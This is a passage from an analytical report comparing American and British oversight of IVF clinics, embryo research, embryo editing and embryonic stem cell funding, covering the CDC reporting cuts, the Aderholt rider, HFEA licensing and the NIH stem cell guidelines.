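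In San Francisco, a federal jury awarded five patients about $15 million in 2021. It put 90 percent of the responsibility on Chart Industries, which made the tank, and 10 percent on the clinic. Jurors heard evidence that Chart had known of a fault in the tank's electronic controller. Patients' claims against the clinic went to private arbitration, where the public learns much less. In Ohio, one couple argued that their embryos were persons, which could have allowed a wrongful death claim. The courts rejected the argument, and University Hospitals settled with many families.

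In February 2024, Alabama's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument, holding that frozen embryos were children under the state's wrongful death law. The case concerned embryos that a hospital patient had removed from storage and dropped. Within days, several clinics stopped offering IVF because they feared liability for ordinary accidents. In less than three weeks, the legislature gave IVF providers immunity from lawsuits and prosecution over damage to embryos. The law led clinics to resume IVF, but it also removed one of the few ways patients could hold a careless laboratory accountable.

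### The profession's reply

ASRM has long maintained that fertility care is already among the most heavily regulated fields of American medicine. ASRM's *The Impact of Federal Funding Cuts on Patients, Providers, and the Field* lists items the FDA oversees, including fertility drugs, the fluids embryos grow in, incubators, transfer catheters and donated tissue. It adds that many regarded the combination of SART's voluntary data and the CDC's compulsory data as "a model for transparency and accountability".

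The society has a point about disclosure, because few other medical specialties publish results clinic by clinic. But most of the items on its list are materials used in a treatment. A clinic can buy approved fluids and catheters, screen every donor, and still perform a procedure that nobody outside the clinic has reviewed. Britain, by contrast, requires a licence for the treatment itself.

Defenders of light rules also argue that patients have done well under them. The number of cycles more than doubled in the decade to 2021, and clinics could offer ICSI and better freezing as soon as they learned how. A legislature might have set worse rules. For example, Italy's 2004 law on assisted reproduction required doctors to create no more than three embryos at a time and to transfer them all at once, until the country's constitutional court struck down those provisions in 2009. ASRM, by contrast,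 could revise its limits whenever the evidence changed.

The fall in multiple births supports this argument, and the spread of ICSI counts partly against it. In both cases the evidence came from routine records of what clinics did and what happened to their patients, and light rules are much easier to defend while somebody is collecting those records.

### The dismissal of the CDC team

On April 1, 2025, the Trump administration dismissed all six members of the CDC team that ran the reporting system, as part of wider cuts at HHS. Axios' *As Trump administration champions IVF, it cuts key CDC staff* noted that President Trump had called himself the "fertilization president". In The Hill's *HHS layoffs undercut Trump’s pledge to be ‘fertilization president’*, a former employee said that twelve projects had stopped and nobody else could do them.

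Congress had not repealed the 1992 Act, so clinics were still required to report data and the CDC was still required to publish it. An HHS spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2025) that "all statutorily required positions will remain intact". Clinics could keep sending data through Westat, a contractor that had collected it for the CDC since 2004. But Westat had worked alongside government specialists who analysed and published the figures.

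Congress responded in the spending law for 2026. In its report, the Senate committee directed the CDC to restore the programme to full capacity, rehire fertility experts and keep publishing. The House, in its report, also asked for new information on health complications among egg donors and patients, how many embryos clinics create in each cycle and what happens to those embryos. Lawmakers adopted both sets of instructions in the statement accompanying the law, but not in its text. Agencies usually follow such instructions, though courts generally do not treat them as binding.

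By November 20, 2026, the CDC had not made the reporting changes, according to the Congressional Research Service. It also had not published an annual report for any year after 2021. It has released the underlying data for 2022, when it counted 98,289 infants born through assisted reproduction. The CDC used to publish figures two to three years after the year they covered, so those for 2023 would normally be out by now. A patient choosing a clinic at the end of 2026 therefore has federal data about four years old. SART still publishes newer results for its members, but not every clinic belongs to it.

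The 1992 Act was permanent law, unlike an appropriations rider, which Congress has to renew. It still came close to failing because so few people carried it out.

### Scoring embryos

Private companies now offer patients much more information about their embryos than clinics could provide in the 1990s. A clinic removes a few cells from an embryo when it is about five days old, and a laboratory reads their DNA. Doctors have used such tests for years to avoid serious conditions caused by a single gene, such as cystic fibrosis. Companies including Genomic Prediction, Orchid and Herasight sell polygenic scores, which add up the small effects of many genetic variants to estimate an embryo's risk of conditions such as diabetes, and some companies also predict intelligence.

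The likely gains are small. Ehud Karavani, Shai Carmi and colleagues calculated in 2019 that choosing the highest-scoring embryo from a typical batch would add about 2.5 IQ points on average. Parents cannot easily tell whether they got what they paid for, since they cannot compare their child with the children they might have had from the other embryos. The American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics advised in 2024 against offering polygenic screening as a clinical service, but companies can sell it without the college's permission.

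The American Society for Reproductive Medicine says the FDA regulates genetic tests for embryos. In practice, the agency has mostly left alone tests that a laboratory designs and performs itself. The FDA issued a general rule in 2024 to change that, but a federal court in Texas struck it down in March 2025. Companies can therefore sell genetic scores for embryos without first showing the FDA that the scores are accurate.

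### Embryo editing and the FDA rider

Gene editing would change an embryo instead of choosing among several. The usual plan is to inject the egg at fertilization with an editing tool such as CRISPR, which cuts DNA at a chosen point. If it works, every cell in the resulting person carries the change, and their children can inherit it. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins from embryos he had edited to resist HIV. A Chinese court later sentenced him to three years in prison.

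Embryo editing is still unreliable. CRISPR may cut in the wrong place or change only some of an embryo's cells. A laboratory can test only a few cells without destroying the embryo, so it may approve an embryo with serious errors in the untested cells. The medical need is also limited, because most couples at risk of passing on a serious disease can use screening to find an unaffected embryo. In Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026), Ashley Smart cites an estimate that fewer than a dozen US births a year involve couples who would pass one of 19 single-gene disorders to every embryo.

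Investors have funded efforts to create gene-edited babies anyway. Preventive, a California company, has raised almost $30 million privately, reportedly from backers including OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, according to KTVU's *Bay Area scientist launches new company with sights on gene-edited babies*. In 2025, the biotech entrepreneur Cathy Tie announced a company first called Manhattan Project, which she told NPR would work "in the light, with transparency and with good intentions" (Michigan Public, 2025). The company closed in March 2026 after a conflict between its founders, and Tie started another, Origin Genomics. Another company, Bootstrap Bio, advertises an interest in intelligence.

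An appropriations rider, nicknamed the Aderholt Amendment after Representative Robert Aderholt of Alabama, stops these companies from starting pregnancies in the United States. Congress has attached it to the FDA's funding every year for about a decade. It forbids the FDA to spend money on acknowledging an application for a trial in which researchers intentionally create or modify a human embryo to carry a heritable genetic change.

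The rider relies on the same drug law that the FDA used against cytoplasmic transfer. A company must file an application before testing such a product on people, and the trial may normally begin 30 days after the FDA receives it unless the agency objects. If Congress had only stopped the FDA from replying, a trial might have gone ahead by default. Congress therefore also required the government to treat any such application as never received, so the 30 days never start.

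The rider and Dickey–Wicker are both clauses in spending laws, but Dickey–Wicker withholds money from researchers, who can look for it elsewhere, while the rider withholds money from the FDA, whose permission everyone needs. A private company has no other agency to ask. Ben Hurlbut, who studies science and society at Arizona State University, told Undark that the rider has "held a line" and bought time for debate. But it also prevents the FDA from considering even a careful proposal for a couple with no other way of having a healthy, genetically related child.

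Under the rider, a company can still edit embryos in a laboratory with private money, provided that nobody transfers them to a womb and state law allows the work. The rider does not affect the screening companies. Licence terms can also restrict laboratory work. The Broad Institute, a research centre in Massachusetts that licenses several editing tools, told Undark that its written licences prohibit any use to modify the human germline, though nonprofit institutions do not need a licence for internal research.

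Companies can also try to work abroad. Preventive has considered the United Arab Emirates, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Undark cites, and a founder of Bootstrap Bio has talked about testing gene editing on adults in Próspera, a lightly regulated zone in Honduras. John Zhang, who runs a fertility clinic in New York, had already transferred an embryo in Mexico after using a related technique that replaces an egg's mitochondria. The baby was born in 2016. In a letter sent in 2017, more than a year after the birth, the FDA told Zhang to stop marketing the procedure in the United States.

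Preventive's founder, Lucas Harrington, has denied a report that the company had found a couple willing to take part. According to KQED, he says the company will not bring a baby to term until it has done enough research to show that the technique is safe. For work abroad, the company itself judges how much research is enough, subject to the host country's requirements. Max Berry, co-founder of the biotech company Nucleostream, told a conference in Berkeley in 2025 that a well-funded group could probably implant edited embryos abroad within 12 to 24 months, but three scientific and industry groups in gene and cell therapy wrote the same year that understanding the risks would take "much more than a decade".

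Origin Genomics says it will operate only in the United States, so it cannot start a pregnancy unless Congress changes the rider or lets it lapse. Tie's previous company openly campaigned to revise the rider. Without it, a company would still have to file an application, and the FDA could put the trial on hold. But the decision would pass from Congress to the agency's reviewers, who would have 30 days to object.

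## The United Kingdom: one licence for public and private embryo research

In the United Kingdom, anyone doing research on a human embryo needs a licence from a single national regulator, whoever pays for the work. Research without a licence is a crime. Parliament created this system in 1990, when American embryo research had neither federal money nor a federal regulator.

### From Warnock to the 1990 Act

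In 1982, four years after Louise Brown's birth, the British government appointed a committee on IVF and embryo research, chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock. In its 1984 report, the committee concluded that the embryo had a special status, though not that of a person. It recommended that a new statutory authority license both fertility treatment and embryo research, and that no embryo be used in research beyond 14 days after fertilisation.

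Three of the committee's sixteen members opposed all research on embryos, and another four opposed creating embryos for research. Warnock published their dissents with the report. The report still led to a law, unlike the American board's unanimous report of 1979.

Legislation took six years. In the meantime, the Medical Research Council (MRC), which distributes public money for medical research, and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists set up a Voluntary Licensing Authority in March 1985, according to AIM25's archive record *Joint Medical Research Council and RCOG Voluntary Licensing Authority*. It inspected clinics and approved research projects, public and private. Because this was self-regulation, a clinic could ignore it without breaking the law. It was also cheap to run. A minister told MPs that the MRC would pay for it from its government grant (Hansard (1985)), and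 another put the cost for 1985–86 at £82,000, of which the Royal College would pay a share (Hansard (1986)).

The Spectator (1986) complained that the two bodies had rushed into a "legislative vacuum" and had unnecessarily tied IVF to embryo experiments, since 15 of the 25 clinics then offering IVF did no experiments. The authority also had a conflict of interest, because the MRC itself paid for embryo research.

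In February 1985 the Commons voted 238 to 66 for a bill that would have banned embryo research, but its opponents used up the time it needed to become law. When the government published its own plans in 1987, The Scientist's *UK Embryo Research Law Is Now In Embryo* reported that, judging by earlier votes, four in five MPs believed the embryo should have all the rights of a human being. Ministers avoided taking sides by putting two versions of the main clause in their bill, one allowing licensed research and the other banning it, and letting MPs vote according to conscience.

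In April 1990 MPs voted 364 to 193 for licensing embryo research. Scientists and patients had campaigned for this for five years. Days before the vote, a London team reported that women at risk of passing on inherited diseases had become pregnant after the team tested their embryos. The report gave MPs a concrete example of what the research could do.

The *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990* forbids anyone to create, keep or use an embryo outside the body "except in pursuance of a licence". The maximum penalty is two years in prison for unlicensed work and ten years for acts that no licence can authorize, such as keeping an embryo after the primitive streak appears.

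### Getting and keeping a research licence

The Act created the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which began work in 1991. Doctors and embryo researchers cannot chair it, and they must hold fewer than half of the other seats.

A laboratory applies separately for each research project and names one person legally responsible for it. Outside scientists review the plan, a research ethics committee has to approve it, and HFEA inspectors visit the laboratory. An HFEA licence committee then grants a licence only if it is satisfied that the project is necessary or desirable for a purpose listed in the law, such as understanding miscarriage or serious disease, and that the researchers need to use human embryos. A research licence lasts up to three years. The committee publishes its minutes, so outsiders can read its reasons.

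The HFEA must inspect licensed premises at least every two years. It can add conditions to a licence, suspend it or revoke it. A suspension takes effect immediately. If the licence holder challenges any other sanction, the sanction normally does not take effect until the appeals are over, which can take many months.

### Gene editing at the Francis Crick Institute

In September 2015 Kathy Niakan, a biologist at the Francis Crick Institute in London, applied to add gene editing to her existing licence. She wanted to learn which genes an embryo needs in its first week by disabling them one at a time, starting with OCT4. Patients had donated the embryos after finishing IVF.

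The licence committee approved the request in January 2016, on condition that no editing began until an ethics committee had also agreed. Nobody could legally have used the embryos to start a pregnancy, because the current text of *Activities governed by the Act* allows doctors to transfer only "permitted embryos", which exclude those with edited nuclear DNA.

Niakan's team practised on mouse embryos and human stem cells, then edited 41 human embryos and stopped the experiment after seven days. They reported in 2017 that embryos without working OCT4 usually failed to form a proper blastocyst. They later re-examined their data and found that the editing had sometimes removed large stretches of DNA near the target, which is a strong reason not to use the method in a pregnancy yet.

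The Crick gets its core funding from the MRC and two charities, Cancer Research UK and Wellcome. An American laboratory with a similar mix of public and charitable funding would have had to keep federal money out of its embryo research. Shoukhrat Mitalipov's team at Oregon Health & Science University also published embryo editing experiments in 2017, and used no federal funds for them. The university's committees reviewed the experiments, but no outside body was required to review them.

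### Mitochondrial donation

British regulators took much longer over mitochondrial donation, which lets a woman with faulty mitochondria have a genetically related child without passing on a serious disease. In the method used at the Newcastle Fertility Centre, embryologists fertilize the patient's egg and a donor's egg, then replace the nuclear DNA in the donor's egg with the nuclear DNA from the patient's. The resulting embryo has the parents' nuclear DNA and mostly the donor's mitochondria.

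Parliament amended the 1990 Act in 2008 so that it could later permit mitochondrial donation by a separate vote. Expert panels reviewed the technique's safety several times, and Parliament approved it in 2015. The HFEA ordered another review before allowing cautious use in December 2016. It licensed a clinic in Newcastle in 2017 and still has to approve each patient individually.

In July 2025 the Newcastle team reported that eight babies had been born to seven of the 22 women who had begun the procedure. All the babies were healthy at birth, and the share of faulty mitochondrial DNA in their blood ranged from undetectable to 16 percent, below the level that usually causes disease. The numbers are small and the children are young, so the team is still monitoring them. Still, this is better evidence than the United States got from cytoplasmic transfer.

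The drawback was a delay of about eight years between the vote in Parliament and the first birth. Some women presumably became too old for treatment in that time. The public also learned little. The Guardian revealed the first births in 2023 through a freedom of information request, and the HFEA would say only that there had been fewer than five. But licensing made the clinic answer to a regulator well before the public could judge the results. The HFEA's scientific committee received an update from Newcastle in October 2024, according to the *Minutes of the Authority Meeting 20 November 2024* (2024), months before the full results came out.

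### Add-ons, fines and online clinics

The HFEA has less control over ordinary fertility treatment than its licensing power suggests. Clinics often sell IVF patients "add-ons", optional extras meant to improve the chance of a baby. Euronews' *Costly IVF add-ons fail to show benefits, new study finds* (June 2026) reported more evidence against them. The HFEA publishes ratings of the evidence for add-ons but cannot stop a licensed clinic from selling one that doesn't work. British patients can therefore pay for unproven extras, much as American couples paid for ICSI they did not need.

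The HFEA's *Modernising fertility law* (2023), its main proposal for reform, explains why the regulator finds its existing sanctions hard to use. The HFEA cannot fine a clinic. It can suspend a licence or add conditions only if it has, or suspects it has, grounds to revoke the licence. Revoking a licence may close a clinic and interrupt its patients' treatment, so a clinic that fails to meet standards can continue for longer than it should. The HFEA wants the power to impose fines, though some people it consulted warned that rich clinics would treat them as a business expense.

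Some companies now arrange fertility care online and leave only the legally restricted steps, such as egg collection, to licensed clinics. A few have listed an "HFEA regulatory fee" in their prices even though the HFEA does not regulate them. One of these online companies, Apricity, closed suddenly in December 2024. The HFEA's *House of Lords debate* (2026), a briefing for peers, again asked for powers over such services, as well as an explicit duty to protect patients, which the Act does not contain. Patients now pay privately for 73 percent of treatment, and the Act covers both private and National Health Service patients.

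According to the same briefing, licensed treatment is very safe, with incidents in less than 1 percent of more than 100,000 cycles in 2024–25. This low rate is reassuring about laboratory accidents, but it does not show whether patients got what they paid for. The government has not committed to a new law. In January 2026 the health minister Baroness Merron said the government was "continuing to engage" with the HFEA about its priorities (Parallel Parliament's *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority* (2026)).

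### Research the Act did not foresee

Scientists can now grow stem cells into structures that imitate parts of an early embryo. These embryo models could help explain why pregnancies fail. Most experts do not regard them as embryos, and Cave (2025) explains in *Advocating distinct regulatory paths for embryos and embryo-like structures* that they therefore fall into a "regulatory gap" in Britain, because the embryo rules do not apply and no others were written for them. Separate rules do cover the stem cells used to make them.

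This gap affects publicly and privately funded research alike, because even a law that applies to both can miss a new technique that falls outside its definitions. In 2024 a group of scientists and a charity published a voluntary code for embryo models, much as the MRC and the Royal College had done for embryos in 1985. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent advisory body, supports the code for now but wants Parliament to ban implanting a model in a person or an animal. It advises against treating models as embryos, because a similar legal interpretation has effectively stopped the research in Australia.

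There are also proposals to extend the 14-day limit. BioNews' *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days* reported the HFEA's proposal in 2024. In December 2026 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics (2026) recommended a maximum of 30 days. Under the Council's proposal, researchers who wanted to go past day 14 would have to justify a specific limit for their project, which the HFEA would enforce as a licence condition.

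In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body*, Anna Smajdor, an ethicist at the University of Oslo, objected that the original limit had barely restricted anyone, that scientists began asking for more time once they could use it, and that those promising medical benefits have the most to gain. Her history is right, and it is a fair reason to be suspicious of a limit that is extended whenever it starts to restrict research. But only Parliament can change the British limit, and until it does, growing an embryo past that limit is a serious crime, whereas no federal law forbids it in the United States.

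### Did the funding ban cause the American gap?

In Britain, private embryo research laboratories are bound by criminal law, not by public grants. NIH grants in the 1980s would not have bound private American clinics either. So although Britain has both public funding for embryo research and strong oversight, and the United States has neither, the comparison does not show that the American funding ban caused the oversight gap.

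The ban probably weakened oversight indirectly. A public funder has experts and influence, and the MRC used both to help supervise private clinics before any law required it. NIH had no such role. In *The New Abortion*, a legal history based on archives, Fox and Ziegler (2025) write that the 1979 ethics board saw federal funding as a step towards a law that would permit and regulate IVF. But the timing suggests that the ban was not the main cause. NIH was free to fund the research between 1993 and 1996, yet Congress came no closer to licensing private laboratories. This is weak evidence because the period was short, but it is consistent with the British case.

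A rival explanation is that abortion politics blocked a federal statute. Fox and Ziegler found a confidential memo from February 1980 that supports it. In it, officials told the health secretary, Patricia Harris, that acting on the board's advice could help hundreds of thousands of couples, but public protest was inevitable and Congress would probably react badly. Americans United for Life, an anti-abortion group, claimed to have gathered more than 12,000 letters and 40,000 signatures against funding IVF research.

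After that, however, the two sides mostly avoided the subject. Abortion opponents disliked the destruction of embryos, but many Americans saw IVF as a way to create life, and attacking it could have weakened support for overturning *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 Supreme Court decision that protected abortion. The National Organization for Women used this against them in 1981, when it told Congress that a proposed anti-abortion amendment to the Constitution would severely restrict IVF. Abortion-rights groups avoided the subject too, because by the late 1980s they were campaigning to keep government out of reproductive decisions, and asking for a federal IVF regulator would have been awkward. Politicians therefore had little to gain from proposing one.

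This explanation is more convincing than the usual one, that a loud fight over abortion made agreement on IVF impossible. Britain had that kind of fight too. Most MPs who voted in 1985 wanted to ban embryo research, and the 1990 Act also changed the abortion law, setting a 24-week limit for most abortions. But British parties were not organized around abortion, and the government could guarantee Parliament a vote. Both countries had opposition to embryo research, so that opposition alone cannot explain why only one of them passed a law.

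The remaining explanation is the American habit of leaving medicine to states and professions. In 1980 Harris's department maintained that regulating infertility services was the states' job, and many Republicans agreed when Congress considered IVF rules in 1984. Professional societies also helped shape the 1992 law on clinics' success rates. This habit explains the oversight of clinics well, because American surgeons do not need federal permission for a new operation either. It explains the oversight of research less well, because the federal government regulates privately funded drug trials. British doctors were also used to governing themselves, as the voluntary authority showed, but Parliament overrode them.

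The 1992 law fits both explanations. Fox and Ziegler attribute its passage partly to its narrowness and note that it did not even settle whether IVF had to remain legal. Leaving that question open avoided the abortion dispute and also suited the profession.

On this evidence, the funding ban looks more like another result of abortion politics than the cause of the gap in oversight. Fear of protest discouraged Harris from both funding IVF research and regulating it. The habit of deference then made it easy to leave the clinics unregulated. Comparing two countries cannot settle this, because they also differ in how they pay for health care and make laws.

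The mutual avoidance ended after the Supreme Court overturned *Roe* in 2022. Anti-abortion groups began campaigning openly against IVF, and a Senate bill to protect access to it failed in 2024. Fox and Ziegler propose a federal system that would license clinics and approve clinical research on new techniques, while leaving the most contested choices to the states. They acknowledge that abortion regulations have mostly served as steps towards a ban, and that opponents of IVF could use a licensing law the same way.

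## Embryonic stem cells: rules from scientists, a state and the return of federal money

In November 1998 James Thomson, a biologist at the University of Wisconsin, reported that he had isolated human embryonic stem cells. These cells come from embryos about five days old. They can multiply indefinitely in the laboratory and turn into almost any type of cell in the body, so researchers hoped to use them to replace diseased or injured tissue. Extracting them destroys the embryo, so the Dickey–Wicker Amendment barred federal funding for the work. Geron, a small biotechnology company in Menlo Park, California, paid for much of it instead.

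Over the next eleven years, the scientific establishment, the state of California and finally the federal government each wrote rules for this research, but no set of rules covered all researchers.

### Geron's ethics board

Geron began funding stem cell research at three universities in 1995. Its patent counsel recalled in Pharmaceutical Executive's *Stem cells ethics patents and politics biotech roundtable* that drug companies were unwilling to invest in such a politically sensitive field. Geron's managers expected a public argument about the ethics of the work. The vice president for research, Thomas Okarma, set up an Ethics Advisory Board in 1998, according to *Geron Corporation and the Role of Ethics Advice* (Eaton, Farquharson and Ozawa, 2004).

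The board wrote guidelines and published its findings, along with dissenting views, in a bioethics journal, the *Hastings Center Report*, so outsiders could read and criticize its reasoning. But Counterbalance's *Private Sector Oversight*, taken from a report by the American Association for the Advancement of Science and the Institute for Civil Society, pointed out that a company could ignore such a board. It also argued that boards are most credible when they review research at the start. Geron's board first met in September 1998, three years after the funding began and about two months before Thomson published, which was too late to influence how he obtained the cells.

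Other companies gave their boards no more power. Elias (2001), in *Absent federal oversight, stem cell companies police themselves*, reported that Michael West, the chief executive of Advanced Cell Technology, said his shareholders would think him irresponsible if he gave his board a veto. The board's chairman, Ronald Green of Dartmouth College, said his power lay in being able to protest publicly if the company broke the board's guidelines. He would not give the reporter a copy, however, so outsiders would have had trouble recognizing a breach. According to a summary, the guidelines dealt mostly with handling eggs and embryos. For instance, two researchers who had not done the experiment had to witness the disposal of the material and sign the laboratory notebook.

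Brian (2012), in *Assessing Corporate Bioethics*, thinks critics have been too quick to dismiss corporate bioethics boards as public relations. Advanced Cell Technology modelled its board on an institutional review board, with scientists, philosophers, clinicians and a member of the community. The board reviewed the company's embryo and stem cell experiments for about ten years. Brian observes that university review boards also sit inside the institutions they oversee and meet in private, which is a fair reply to complaints about secrecy. But Advanced Cell Technology could overrule its board whenever it liked, while a university may not overrule its board's refusal of a federally funded study, and the federal Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP) can investigate the university's board.

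Geron faced stronger oversight when it wanted to put cells into patients, because the FDA's clinical trial rules applied to it as they did to any other company. The agency twice held up Geron's trial for spinal cord injuries before letting it begin in 2010. Geron abandoned the trial a year later to save money.

### Patents on the cells

The Wisconsin Alumni Research Foundation (WARF), a nonprofit that manages the university's patents, owned the rights to Thomson's discovery and licensed some of them to Geron. MIT Technology Review partly blamed the government for this arrangement, because the government's reluctance to fund the research had allowed Geron to demand an exclusive licence in return for funding the work.

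In August 2001 WARF sued Geron, which was claiming exclusive rights to more cell types. UW–Madison's *WARF sues to preserve stem cell access* (2001) reported WARF's fear that Geron would shut other researchers out. The two settled five months later. According to UW–Madison's *Stem cell deal reached* (2002), Geron kept exclusive rights to develop treatments and diagnostic tests from nerve, heart muscle and pancreatic islet cells. University and government scientists could use the patents for research without paying royalties. Other companies had to collaborate with Geron or buy a licence at market rates, and some could not afford access. *Innovation in Biomedicine* reports that the embryologist Jeanne Loring said her start-up collapsed because it could not get cells from WARF at a reasonable price.

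The patents affected laboratories with no connection to Wisconsin. Scientists at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) derived their own cells with money from California and Geron, but UCSF still warned recipients in its *Institution Material Transfer Agreement* that Wisconsin might have patent rights over them. WARF also used its position as patent holder to set ethical limits. Its subsidiary WiCell, which distributed Wisconsin's cells, signed an agreement with the federal government in September 2001 that barred scientists from placing the cells in a womb or mixing them with an intact embryo. No federal law prohibited either. For a while, WARF had more say over privately funded stem cell research than any federal agency did, but it answered to nobody for how it used that power, and the main patents expired in 2015.

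### Bush's cut-off date

In January 1999 government lawyers concluded that Dickey–Wicker barred federal funding for deriving stem cells but not for studying them afterwards. NIH published guidelines on that basis in 2000, but had funded no research under them when George W. Bush became president.

On August 9, 2001, Bush announced that federal money could pay for research only on stem cell lines that already existed. A line is a population of cells grown from a single embryo. The embryos had to be left over from fertility treatment, and the donors had to have consented and not been paid. The President's Council on Bioethics, which Bush set up to advise him, later explained that the embryos used to make the existing lines had already been destroyed. Refusing to fund later lines, it said, meant that taxpayers would not encourage anyone to destroy more. Scientists could still make new lines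 with private money.

Bush said that more than 60 lines existed, but only about 21 became available to researchers. Some of the others grew poorly, and some owners were not ready to share their lines. Scientists soon wanted newer lines, including ones that carried the mutations that cause particular diseases. In 2004 Douglas Melton of Harvard reported that he had derived 17 new lines with money from the university, the Howard Hughes Medical Institute and a diabetes charity.

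A scientist with an NIH grant could use it to study a line from July 2001 but not one from September. Universities had to make sure that no federal money was spent on the newer lines. NIH accepted careful accounting for much of this work, but many universities feared making a mistake, so they set up separate rooms with duplicate equipment. The newer lines were often more useful, and NIH had no say over how scientists obtained or used them.

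The older, federally approved lines did not necessarily come from better practice. In 2008 the philosopher Robert Streiffer examined their consent forms and found serious shortcomings in several. Bush's policy required informed consent, but the government had not looked closely at what donors were told.

### The National Academies' guidelines

In 2005 the National Academies, a private body that advises the government on science, published guidelines for all research on human embryonic stem cells, whoever paid for it. The Academies asked each institution to set up an embryonic stem cell research oversight (ESCRO) committee of scientists, experts in law and ethics, and members of the public.

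In its guidelines, the National Academies (2007) sorted research by how much review it needed. Most laboratory work on existing lines could proceed once the scientist had notified the institution and passed the reviews already required by law. Deriving a new line needed the ESCRO committee's approval, as did many experiments that put human stem cells into animals. Scientists were not to grow an embryo for more than 14 days or put human stem cells into the early embryos of monkeys or apes. The National Academies also opposed paying women more than their expenses for their eggs.

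Compliance with the guidelines was voluntary. According to the National Academies' *Guidelines released for embryonic stem cell research*, the committee behind them urged private funders, journals, universities and professional societies to insist on compliance. A university could discipline an employee who ignored its policy, and a journal could reject a paper. But nobody could inspect an institution that had not adopted the guidelines, or punish one that had adopted them but applied them badly. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Stem cell guidelines get mixed reception* reported that some critics had hoped for more vigorous oversight.

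Five years later the National Academies (2010) wrote that most major US research institutions had adopted the guidelines "wholly or in large part". They were judging their own work and gave no figures, so this is fairly weak evidence of how closely scientists followed the rules. The committee's admission in the same report that one rule "may be widely overlooked" is more convincing. That rule required consent from everyone whose eggs or sperm went into an embryo, including anonymous donors, and some states and institutions had declined to adopt it.

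Institutions could also adapt the guidelines. Oregon Health & Science University drew on them for its 2008 policy, which allows scientists to create embryos for research and edit their genes, according to *Limitations of gene editing assessments in human preimplantation embryos*. Committees that grew out of this system reviewed the university's later embryo editing experiments.

Universities probably volunteered because they already ran review boards, they wanted to reassure the public, and a scandal could have endangered the rest of their funding. A fertility clinic or a company working alone had fewer of these reasons. Matthews and Yang say it is unclear whether any ESCRO committee reviews privately funded research on embryos at clinics.

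### California's $3 billion

In November 2004, 59 percent of California's voters approved Proposition 71, which let the state borrow $3 billion for stem cell research and gave priority to work that the federal government was unlikely to fund. The measure created the California Institute for Regenerative Medicine (CIRM) to distribute the money.

CIRM turned much of the National Academies' advice into binding conditions on its grants. *Responsible Oversight of Human Stem Cell Research* explains that each institution needed a committee to review, approve and oversee the stem cell research CIRM paid for. The rules went further than the Academies' advice on egg donation, which involves hormone injections and minor surgery. Researchers had to check that a donor understood what she had agreed to, and the institution had to pay for medical care if the donation harmed her. CIRM could audit its grantees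 and withhold money from those that broke the rules.

Like NIH's rules, these were funding conditions and bound only those who took the money. Geron accepted them in 2011, when CIRM approved a $25 million loan for its spinal cord trial. The company had drawn about $6.5 million when it abandoned the trial that November, and it repaid the money. For other research, California passed a separate law in 2006. It required an oversight committee to approve all human embryonic stem cell research in the state, whatever the source of funds, and to report to the health department. This was closer to the British approach, although local committees made the decisions and the state did not license laboratories. A company could avoid the law by moving to a state without one.

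CIRM had its own problems with accountability. Most of its 29 board members came from institutions with a stake in its grants, according to the Sacramento Bee's *Tangled loyalties at top of stem cell institute* (2007). Members had to abstain from decisions affecting their own institutions, but in 2007 one wrote to CIRM's staff to support a disputed grant to the institute he ran. After a critical review by the Institute of Medicine in 2012, board members from institutions eligible for funding stopped voting on individual grants.

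Voters gave CIRM another $5.5 billion in 2020, so its conditions have outlasted the federal policy that prompted them. It still turns down prominent applicants. In September 2026 it rejected Stanford University's proposal for a $12 million clinical trial, which CIRM's scientific reviewers had scored at 90 out of 100 (Jensen, 2026, *New Era at the $12 Billion California Stem Cell Agency*). CIRM's staff said scientific quality alone was not necessarily enough to justify the investment.

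### The 2009 NIH guidelines

President Obama revoked Bush's policy in March 2009, and NIH issued new guidelines in July. Federal money could now pay for research on newer lines if they came from embryos left over from fertility treatment and the donors had freely given informed consent. NIH listed acceptable lines in a public registry. Most research organizations then revised their own policies to conform to these guidelines.

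Dickey–Wicker still barred NIH from paying anyone to derive a line, but NIH could refuse to list one. A private laboratory that wanted NIH-funded scientists to use its cells had to show that it had obtained the embryos properly, even if it had never received federal money. In 2010 NIH turned down dozens of lines from a Chicago fertility clinic because the clinic's consent form asked donors to give up legal claims.

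This gave the government influence over private work that it had not had under Bush, but not over companies that did not share their cells. Lines from cloned embryos, or from embryos created for research, also remained outside the NIH guidelines because NIH would not fund work on them. The National Academies advised institutions to keep their ESCRO committees and to continue following the Academies' guidelines where NIH had none. The Academies then disbanded the group that had kept those guidelines up to date.

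### Sherley v. Sebelius

Two scientists who worked on adult stem cells, James Sherley and Theresa Deisher, sued the health secretary, Kathleen Sebelius, in August 2009. They argued that the new policy broke the Dickey–Wicker Amendment and made it harder for them to win NIH grants.

On August 23, 2010, federal judge Royce Lamberth ordered NIH to stop funding the research while the case went on. The rider forbids spending on "research in which" an embryo is destroyed. Lamberth held that deriving the cells and studying them were parts of the same research, even if different people did them years apart. On that reading, Bush's policy had been illegal too. NIH told scientists in its own laboratories to stop their experiments and suspended its review of new grants.

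An appeals court put the order on hold after 17 days. In April 2011 it ruled for NIH by two votes to one. The majority found the rider ambiguous and NIH's interpretation reasonable, partly because the rider uses the present tense and a scientist studying an existing line is not destroying an embryo. The case ended in January 2013, when the Supreme Court declined to hear it.

The order did not apply to privately funded laboratories, so it stopped only the research that had to meet NIH's standards. If the plaintiffs had won, scientists could have continued with other funding, and NIH's consent rules would have lost most of their force. A court can strike down a law that covers everyone, but it can also end funding conditions by deciding that the government may not spend the money.

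### The 2026 pause

On January 23, 2026, NIH stopped considering new lines for its registry. NIH (2026) said scientists could keep using the 503 lines already listed, more than 200 of which carry mutations associated with disease. It gave no date for ending the pause and asked the public whether other methods could replace embryonic stem cells. The main alternative is induced pluripotent stem cells, which scientists make by reprogramming ordinary body cells, without an embryo.

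NIH has some evidence that demand has fallen. It had not added a stem cell line since December 2023, and its spending on embryonic stem cells has been roughly flat since 2019, while spending on induced cells has grown. *Public Comment* (2026) is from the Charlotte Lozier Institute, which has long argued that scientists do not need embryonic cells.

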